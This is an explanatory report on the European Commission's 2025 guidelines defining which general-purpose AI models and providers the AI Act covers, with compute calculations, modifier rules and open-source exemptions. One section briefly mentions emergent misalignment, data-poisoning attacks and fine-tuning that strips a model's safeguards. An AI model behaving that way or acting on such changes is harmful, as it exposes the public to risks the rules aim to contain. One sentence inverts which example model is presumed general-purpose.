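# The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models

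## What the guidelines are and which AI models they cover

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets part of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. This part sets rules for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. The Commission, the EU's executive, published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the rules began to apply. The guidelines explain which models the rules cover, who counts as a model's provider, which open-source releases are partly exempt, and how the Commission will enforce the rules.

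### Two tiers of duties

The Act sets a lower and an upper tier of duties for providers of general-purpose models. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

Every provider must write technical documentation and keep it current. According to the European Commission's published Q&A, this documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and the provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The provider must also give companies that build products on the model the documents they need to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes recognising when rights holders have reserved their rights,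 and it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the EU market. Some open-source providers are exempt from some of these requirements.

The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. Their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so they could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The Commission can also place a model in this tier by its own decision, regardless of how much computation its training used.

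Providers in the upper tier have all the duties of the lower tier and more. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists these systemic risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

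### How much weight the guidelines carry

The Act's definitions are general, so a company reading them in early 2025 could not easily tell whether they applied to its model. The AI Office therefore ran a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025. It opened with a working document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which already contained provisional answers and numbers. The Commission showed a later version to the member states on 30 June and took advice from experts at its Joint Research Centre. Several of the provisional numbers changed before the final version, the most important by a factor of ten.

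The guidelines bind neither providers nor courts, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that thinks the Commission has misread the law may follow its own reading and defend it in court. Few will want to, because the Commission alone enforces these rules, can fine providers, and has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Its power to fine dates from 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission promises to look at each case on its facts, and it may amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and the market change.

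### From a definition to a number

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. The article doesn't specify how general a model must be, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) give only limited guidance. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) should count as general if its developer trained it on "a large amount of data". Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, but neither recital specifies how much data counts as a large amount.

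The Commission considered a list of qualifying tasks and decided that nobody could write one, given how many uses these models have. The AI Office had also looked at benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, and found them too immature to carry a legal classification. What remained was something a company can check from its own records. In Section 2.1 the Commission sets an indicative criterion, a rule of thumb that the facts of a case can override. A model should count as general-purpose if

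- its training compute, the computation that went into training it, is greater than 10^23 FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text.

Code counts as text, and speech as audio.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a single compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for each. The guidelines cover models that generate language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission holds that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have fewer abilities, but the Commission includes those that work from text because their output is flexible enough to serve many purposes. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and says it will keep looking for a better one.

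### Counting the compute

Annex A.2 of the guidelines offers two methods of estimation. One works from the design of the model:

C = 6PD

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. This approximation suits large dense transformers, the common type of language model that uses every parameter for every token. For other designs, the provider has to count the passes and multiply by the number of operations in each.

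The other method works from the hardware:

C = N·L·H·U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips reach. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

Two of the Commission's examples illustrate the first formula. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 0.6 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it. The smaller model is therefore presumed to be general-purpose, while the larger one is not. This is slightly at odds with recital 98, under which the larger model would seem to qualify unless 3.3 trillion tokens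 is considered too little data.

The hardware formula requires more judgement. For an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, the Commission assumes a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 10^23 FLOP (1.08 × 10^23 before rounding, just over the threshold). In April, the AI Office had assumed 56% utilisation for the same training run and reached 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

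Providers may use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the number they report. They must document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The 30% margin matters near the 10^23 threshold, because if the reported value is between about 7.7 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. The 0.6-billion-parameter model above falls in that range. The Annex contains no special rule for such cases.

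The compute a provider must count depends on the threshold. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts. For the 10^25 FLOP systemic-risk threshold, the count is cumulative and generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 samples of synthetic training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it merges the weights of existing models into a new one, it must add the compute used to train those models. A provider that used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for parameter updates and 6 × 10^23 FLOP to generate private synthetic data would therefore reach 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the systemic-risk threshold, although the parameter updates alone would fall below it.

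Even the cumulative count excludes compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, auxiliary models such as those that score outputs during training, and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. This last exclusion is generous, since much of what the small model can do comes from the large one. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for a Brussels think tank that received support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft, that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor guide to risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. They want the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research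 Centre, is less sceptical of compute as a measure but recommends regular reviews because the thresholds may become outdated. It also notes that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures.

### Transcription, chess and music

A model that meets the criterion can still fall outside the definition, and a model that doesn't meet it can still fall within the definition. In Section 2.1, the Commission gives examples of hypothetical models, nearly all trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

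A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion, since it produces text and has more than enough compute, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because it does only one thing. A chess model does not meet the criterion because it generates neither language nor pictures, and it would be too narrow anyway. A music generator that sings lyrics meets the criterion, because the Commission counts singing as generating speech, but it is not general-purpose if it can competently do nothing except make music.

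The same condition applies in every one of these examples. Calling a model a "transcription model" does not determine whether it is narrow, and it would be much harder to justify classifying a speech model as narrow if it also translated, summarised and answered questions. The provider has to judge this first, and the Commission can disagree later.

One example in the final list appears to be left over from the April draft. The Commission reasons that a model for sharpening images meets the criterion because it can generate images, but the final criterion requires text-to-image generation, which a sharpening tool does not do. The April draft had covered models generating "text and/or images". The outcome is the same under either wording. More importantly, the final list drops the AI Office's April example of a model trained only on code, which it said might be too narrow to count as general-purpose.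 A footnote now classes code as text. The omission is defensible because coding models have become useful for much besides writing programs, but it removes the reassurance that the April draft gave their makers.

### Why 10^22 became 10^23

In April the AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP because it considered this typical for a model with a billion parameters. It based this on four reference models, trained with roughly 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22, 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In a footnote to the final text, the Commission explains that academic groups or research non-profits had trained several of these models for research only, so it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act is meant to cover. It removed the two smallest from the list and added six commercial-scale language models.

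| Reference model (Annex A.3) | Parameters | Training data or chip time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B, images | 1 billion | 200,000 A100 hours | about 10^23 |
| C, language | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D, language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| E, language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
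| F, language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G, language | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H, language | 1 billion | 370,000 H100 hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The new list of examples supports the new threshold reasonably well, but it also shows how much the threshold depends on how developers currently train models. They now train small models on ten times as much text as the draft's 1.1-billion-parameter example received. If that growth continues, the amount of compute typical for a billion-parameter model will rise again.

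The Stack, a technology news site, reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, with another 126 possibly above it. That number can only have grown, because the threshold has not changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold at the end of July 2026, although the law firm's update wrongly dates the guidelines to 2026.

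### The case of the protein model

The strongest objection to the criterion concerns its requirement that a model generate language. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. ESM3 was trained much as language models are, but its tokens represent the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Given part of a protein, it fills in the rest. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. Training the largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the Commission's threshold, but ESM3 does not meet the criterion because it does not generate text or speech.

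Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, think this is a serious mistake. They argue that the Act doesn't say whether generality within one field is enough, and that ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, annotate functions and design proteins step by step. Recital 110 includes lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks, and Annex XIII, which guides the Commission when it places models in the upper tier, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But only general-purpose models can enter that tier, so a criterion based on human language keeps biology models outside the rules that might restrict access to a dangerous one.

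How dangerous ESM3 is remains uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and has no experimental support. They also mistakenly attribute the 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. The developers and EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* page both give that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. According to the model card of *esm3-sm-open-v1*, the small version's training data contains 771 billion tokens. By the 6PD formula, one pass over that data takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so reaching 10^23 would take more than fifteen passes. The downloadable model, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, therefore probably misses the compute half of the criterion too. EvolutionaryScale also removed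 virus data from that model's training set. The version that clearly exceeds the compute threshold can be used only through an interface with safety filters.

A weaker version of the objection still holds, and ESM3 is not the only example that supports it. A hosted copy of the model card for *ESMC 6B*, another protein model, lists its training compute as 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission's answer would have to rest on two points from Section 2.1. First, it wanted a test that thousands of small companies could apply themselves. They can check whether a model generates language, but they would need to hire an evaluator to judge whether it is general within its field. Second, the criterion is only a starting point. A model that doesn't meet it still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and handles a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines don't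 prevent the Commission from finding that ESM3 meets this exception. Their closest example suggests it would not, because they exclude models of weather patterns or physical systems, but only if those models can do just a narrow set of tasks.

The guidelines exclude biology models by default but allow an exception, so the objection that they shut these models out goes too far. A protein company that applies the criterion will conclude that it has no duties, and it has little reason to look further, because the Commission gives no example of a model covered by the exception. Somebody at the AI Office would have to take up the case.

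Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model under the existing definition and designate it as one with systemic risk. It could rewrite Section 2.1 by dropping the language requirement or adding a test for generality within a specialised field. The legislature could amend the Act so that a model can enter the upper tier without first being general-purpose. Or the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods. They favour combining the first two, which seems sensible because the Commission can do both without new legislation. Rewriting Section 2.1 would not be enough alone. The largest ESM3 is at about a ninth of the 10^25 threshold, so a broader criterion would subject it only to the lower tier's paperwork, and the duty to assess and reduce biological risks would still require a separate decision by the Commission.

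## When changing someone else's model makes a company its provider

Most companies that build products on a general-purpose model are not its provider and have none of the duties described above. But a company can become a provider without training a model from scratch, and occasionally without changing the model at all.

### Who counts as a provider

In Section 3.1 of the guidelines, the European Commission applies the Act's definition of a provider to some simple cases. If company A commissions a model from company B and releases it, A is the provider. If A uploads its own model to a repository run by another company, A is still the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

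Placing a model on the market means supplying it on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The supply can take almost any form, including a download, a cloud service, a chatbot, a phone app, or an API (an interface through which customers use a model that runs on someone else's servers).

Internal use can count too, if it is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank would probably be a provider if it built its own general-purpose model and used it to sort job applications from Europeans, even if nobody outside the bank could use the model. The bank probably would not be a provider if it used the model only to tidy up meeting notes. Recital 97 exempts such purely internal uses, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

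Suppose a developer that stays out of the EU supplies a model to a customer elsewhere, and the customer builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market and the developer as its provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other products. If the customer sells there despite that exclusion, the customer becomes the provider. It would then have to document how somebody else trained the model and summarise data it has probably never seen, and the guidelines contain no advice on how to do that.

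Lawyers disagree about whether a company becomes the provider of someone else's model just by putting its own name on it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that it does, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk AI systems. In their example, calling an assistant "PromptCompany-GPT" would make the fictional Prompt Company a provider, but calling it "UnicornGPT" would not. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also treats the name as a possible trigger. But the Act's definition also requires a provider to have developed or commissioned the model, and putting a name on a model doesn't meet that requirement. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, describe an IT company that sells chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4 under its own brand, with added prompts and document search. The company concluded that it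 was not the model's provider, which seems right, although this is only its own assessment.

### A provider's own later training

Section 2.2 defines a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Any later work on the model by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The provider has to keep one set of documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the risks.

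Under the April draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a provider that used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify its own model would have created a distinct model, with its own documentation and training summary. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, notes that under the July guidelines a provider's later development never creates a new model.

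Which company does the training therefore matters a great deal. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training, the work done after pre-training, may have accounted for 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, or two-thirds of the amount used for pre-training. When OpenAI does this work, it is a stage in one model's lifecycle, but another company doing the same work on a finished base model would use twice the compute that normally makes a modifier a provider.

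### The one-third test

Section 3.2 covers downstream modifiers, companies that change a model without being its original provider or acting for that provider. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission adds the indicative criterion that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

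By the 6PD formula, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model (trains it further, usually on specialised data) on 100 million tokens uses about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

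The draft's threshold for modifiers was a fixed figure of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 FLOP at which it presumed a model to be general-purpose. The 7-billion-parameter model would have reached it after about 70 billion tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter model after only 7 billion. The Commission's reason for switching to a relative threshold is that training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. If the modifier trains all the parameters, the number of parameters cancels out:

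6 × P × D(new) > ⅓ × 6 × P × D(original), so D(new) > ⅓ × D(original)

The test therefore comes down to whether the modifier uses more than a third as much data as the original developer did. It treats large and small models equally, as the Commission intended, but is stricter for models trained on less data. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens makes the modifier a presumptive provider if the model was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, but not if it was trained on 15 trillion, although the added training takes the same compute in both cases. One could defend this difference by arguing that new data probably changes a heavily trained model less, but the Commission's argument covers only the number of parameters.

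### When the original compute is unknown

A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute was used to train the original. The European Commission's FAQ lists compute in the information providers must document for the AI Office, but not in what they must give companies building on the model. Endal and colleagues, who work in AI compliance, warn that modifiers may find the original's compute difficult to estimate.

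Section 3.2 sets fallback thresholds for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk.

These fallbacks are usually stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute, because most models in each tier were trained with more compute than the tier's threshold. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, the fallback is about a sixth of the real threshold, so the modifier would reach it after roughly 790 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The ratio is the same for a systemic-risk model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The fallback is more lenient only in exceptional cases, such as a model that the Commission has placed in the upper tier although its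 training used less than 10^25 FLOP. A modifier near the threshold therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for the number of training tokens.

### Repeated changes, API fine-tuning and the 10^25 threshold

Suppose a company trains the 7-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens every quarter. Each round is far below the 5-trillion threshold, but the sixth takes the total past it. The guidelines contain no rule for this. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Act counts compute cumulatively for systemic risk and the Commission stresses responsibility over a model's whole lifecycle. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise stay under the threshold by splitting up its training.

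A running total doesn't help when different companies do the rounds of training. If company B trains a model on 4 trillion more tokens and company C then trains B's version on another 4 trillion, neither adds a third of the original amount of training, but together they add more than half.

It is also unclear who is responsible for modifications below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider is, and suggests that providers use contracts to secure reports, audit rights and compensation from their customers. This inference is doubtful because, under Section 2.2, a model's lifecycle includes only development by the provider or on its behalf. If the original provider is not responsible, nobody has to document the change.

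Fine-tuning through an API first raises the question of who has modified the model. The customer supplies the data, but the weights (the trained parameters) stay on the original provider's servers. In a footnote to Section 3.2, the Commission says that the answer depends on the case and that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the work is part of the original model's lifecycle and the one-third test does not apply. A customer who downloaded the weights and used the same data would have to apply the test. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later FAQ from the AI Office similarly links obligations to the level of modification and to operational control over the resulting system.

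A modification can also take a model without systemic risk past 10^25 FLOP. Say the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, all of it for parameter updates, and the modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24. Under Annex A.1 the compute behind inherited weights counts, so the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the Act presumes systemic risk. But the modifier has used less than a third of the original compute, so the indicative criterion does not make it a provider. The April draft had a separate condition for this case, which applied if the modifier knew or should have known the original figure, but the final Section 3.2 does not include it. Hacker and Holweg welcomed the draft condition because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk tier by dividing development among themselves.

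The gap is limited to original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, any modification that lifts the total past 10^25 FLOP also uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even within the range, the Commission could find that the modification significantly changed the systemic risk.

### What a modifier owes

A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it has limited duties. Under Section 3.2.1, its technical documentation needs to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. Endal and colleagues consider this manageable, since companies usually need most of these records anyway. They are less sure about timing, because providers of models released before 2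 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and it is unclear what this means for a company that modifies such a model between those dates.

If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and under Section 3.2.2 the modifier takes on all the duties of a provider of such a model. Its notification to the Commission must state how much compute it used and how it estimated this. The draft specified that the modifier would have to assess the modified model's risks afresh, using any available information about the original. The FAQ's answer on fine-tuning describes only the lighter duties, so a company that read only that answer could badly underestimate its obligations.

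A modification can also take a model out of the rules. If a company retrains a general-purpose model so narrowly that the only thing it can do competently is transcribe speech, the company has greatly changed the model's generality, but the result is no longer a general-purpose model. The draft stated that such a modifier would not have a provider's duties. The final version omits this statement, but the same conclusion follows from the definition of a general-purpose model.

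### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to the one-third test is that a small amount of training can greatly change how a model behaves. Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which minimal fine-tuning causes large and unexpected changes in behaviour, and to attacks that poison a model with a little malicious data. They imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the organisation is not a provider, it has no duty to assess or reduce the risk it has created. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of hate speech would use only 1/50,000 of the threshold compute.

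Hacker and Holweg were responding to the April draft, which they describe as comparing the modification with the original model's compute. The draft's threshold was in fact fixed, but the description fits the final version, so their objection still applies. They would keep the one-third test and add a "consequence scan", a structured check for major new risks. Either could make the modifier a provider. They sort the common types of modification as follows:

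| Modification | Changes the weights? | Usual result under Hacker and Holweg's test | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and settings | No | Not a provider | Instructions to produce hate speech or deceive |
| Retrieval (the model consults outside documents) | No | Not a provider | Documents with catastrophic potential, such as nuclear files |
| Custom chatbots | No | Not a provider | Posing as a doctor or lawyer without safeguards |
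| Light fine-tuning | Yes | Not a provider | Biased, hateful or otherwise risky data |
| Extensive fine-tuning | Yes | Provider | Extensive evidence that the change is not significant |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Yes | Provider | Tests showing that the risks are stable |
| Removing safeguards from the weights | Yes | Provider | None given |
| Distillation | Trains a separate model | Provider of a new model | None given |

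The top three rows fit poorly with a rule about modified models. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds components such as an interface. By that definition, prompts and retrieval change only the system. Hacker and Holweg themselves expect the Act's rules for high-risk systems to cover the dangerous retrieval cases.

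Their argument is much stronger for fine-tuning. In one of their examples, a model fine-tuned on news reports falsely accuses someone of a crime, and they consider the risk of such errors enough to make the company that fine-tuned it a provider. But many businesses fine-tune on text that names people, so the scan could catch a lot of ordinary companies.

A more direct approach is to measure how much the behaviour has changed. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an external study of this, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They describe two measures. One rates the original and the modified model in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

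d = |change in ability 1| + … + |change in ability 4|

If a model's levels went from 3, 4, 3 and 4 to 3, 5, 4 and 4, the distance would be 2. When successive modifications move each ability in the same direction, their distances add up, which would help with the problem of repeated small changes.

The other measure compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions and corrects for agreement by chance:

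κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models agree 80% of the time and chance alone would produce 50%, κ is 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability ratings because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. This preference limits how far the study can answer Hacker and Holweg's objection, because a model fine-tuned on hate speech may be as able as before and differ only in what it tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this but leave such tendencies to future work. Comparing answers could reveal narrower changes if someone chose the right questions.

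They also consider compute, cost and the amount of data as proxies that are easier to measure. They conclude that the link between compute and behaviour depends on the training method and needs testing. Their protocol is to modify several models to varying degrees, measure the changes in ability, and set a compute threshold only if compute predicts those changes. They did not run these experiments or propose a threshold, so the study provides no evidence that a third is the right fraction. The Commission itself offers only an "expectation" that modifications of this size bring significant change.

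The Commission says in Section 3.2 that the test is primarily forward-looking. Few modifications meet the threshold now, but more may as companies use more compute to make them, and the Commission may change its approach. That explains why the threshold is high, but it doesn't show that compute is the right measure.

The Commission's reasoning about systemic risk implies a better defence. It holds modifiers responsible for changes above the threshold because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards but takes little compute, and cover them in its own risk assessment. For models with systemic risk, the duty to assess these effects would then stay with the company best able to do it. The gap remains for other models, whose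 providers have no such duty.

The Commission also promises to judge each case on its facts, and Section 3.2 leaves room for that. Modifiers become providers if they change the model significantly, and compute is only an indicator of such a change, so the Commission could treat a company as a provider after a drastic modification that used little compute. Its FAQ is more rigid, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. On that wording, the hate-speech fine-tuner could never be a provider. The guidelines should carry more weight, because the Commission has said that it will base enforcement on them, and the FAQ mentions case-by-case assessment elsewhere.

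Endal and colleagues suggest two ways to handle the uncertainty. A cautious company can document every adaptation as though it might trigger a provider's duties. A more pragmatic company can assume it has no such duties unless it crosses the compute threshold or clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risks. The pragmatic approach seems reasonable for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own product manuals, but risky for one that removes the model's safeguards.

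## Which open-source models are exempt, and from what

A provider that releases a general-purpose model openly and free of charge is exempt from three duties: writing technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training content. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model can also use the exemption if its own release meets the conditions. Providers of models with systemic risk cannot use it.

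### Why the exemption exists and where it ends

Recital 102 of the Act, which the European Commission quotes in Section 4.1, gives two reasons for the exemption. Openly released models can support research, innovation and economic growth. They are also already transparent if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. But published weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, so the provider must still meet the two duties on those subjects.

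The transparency argument doesn't justify every part of the exemption. The technical documentation includes energy consumption and the results of the provider's own tests, which nobody can learn from the weights. An authorised representative gives the AI Office a contact in the EU, and publishing the model doesn't provide one. These parts of the exemption make more sense as a way to spare small developers the cost of compliance.

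For models with systemic risk, the Commission says only that an open licence is not enough to exempt the provider. The reason is probably that transparency doesn't remove the dangers that the extra duties for these models address. Anyone can misuse an open model as well as inspect it, and the provider can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. One of the extra duties, protecting the weights against theft, has little purpose once the provider has published them.

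### What the licence must allow

Under Section 4.2.1, the licence must let everyone obtain the model without payment, use it, change it, and pass it on in its original or changed form. The provider may ask for credit and may require copies and derivatives to carry the same or comparable terms. It may also verify users for safety or security reasons, provided that it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. If any of the four rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. The Commission lists some terms that have this effect:

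- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on passing on the model or parts of it
- an additional licence for companies with more than a certain number of users
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

The licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but a provider may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Any such restriction must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular groups. A provider should therefore be able to ban using the model to design biological weapons, but not using it to build competing products, because that ban would protect only the provider's business.

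Many licences are harder to judge because they incorporate an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses. In *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues (2025) treat such restrictions as generally disqualifying, with a possible exception for proportionate safety terms. They wrote the guide as researchers at the Mozilla Foundation, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. On their reading, a provider could lose the exemption because of one overly broad item in a long policy.

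### Payment, advertising and personal data

Even with a suitable licence, a provider loses the exemption if it monetises access to the model. Under Section 4.2.2, a company can give away its model and sell optional support without losing the exemption, but not if users have to buy the support to get the model or make it work.

A company can sell a premium version with more features alongside its free weights and keep the exemption. It loses the exemption if the model is available only on the company's own site and users must either pay for access or see paid advertisements. Selling API access alongside a free download should therefore not affect the exemption. A company that offers the model free to academics but charges businesses loses the exemption and also breaks the licence condition.

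The Commission doesn't say whether the exemption covers the premium version if the provider makes it by training the free model further. Section 2.2 treats the two versions as one model, but only the free one is open. It makes sense to read the exemption as covering only the open version, since the public can't inspect the other.

The Commission treats a demand for personal data like a demand for money, although it insists that personal data is not a commodity. The only exception is when the data is processed solely for the model's security and without commercial gain. A provider could therefore ask for a name and email address on its download page to keep out known attackers, but it would lose the exemption if its marketing department also used the addresses.

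Transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, don't count as monetisation. One microenterprise can therefore sell its model to another without losing the exemption. The guidelines don't specify whether it keeps the exemption if it also sells the model to a larger buyer such as a hospital.

Section 4.2.3 also requires the weights, architecture and usage information to be public, and clear enough for others to use and change the model. The usage information must at least describe the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. A provider that publishes the weights without this information does not qualify, even if the licence is open-source.

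### Llama, Apache 2.0 and Kimi

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* fails the test because it requires a company to request a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* contains the same clause. The Commission names this kind of cap as disqualifying and makes no exception for high ones, so it does not matter that very few companies are that large or that a company that grows past the limit later is unaffected. Both licences also bind users to an acceptable use policy, so they might fail even without the cap.

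Whether a Llama model also belongs in the upper tier depends on its size. Llama 3-8B, which Osborne and colleagues list as not exempt, has 8 billion parameters. By the 6PD formula, it would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, almost six times the most used for any of the Commission's reference models. A dense model fifty times its size would need only about 4 trillion tokens.

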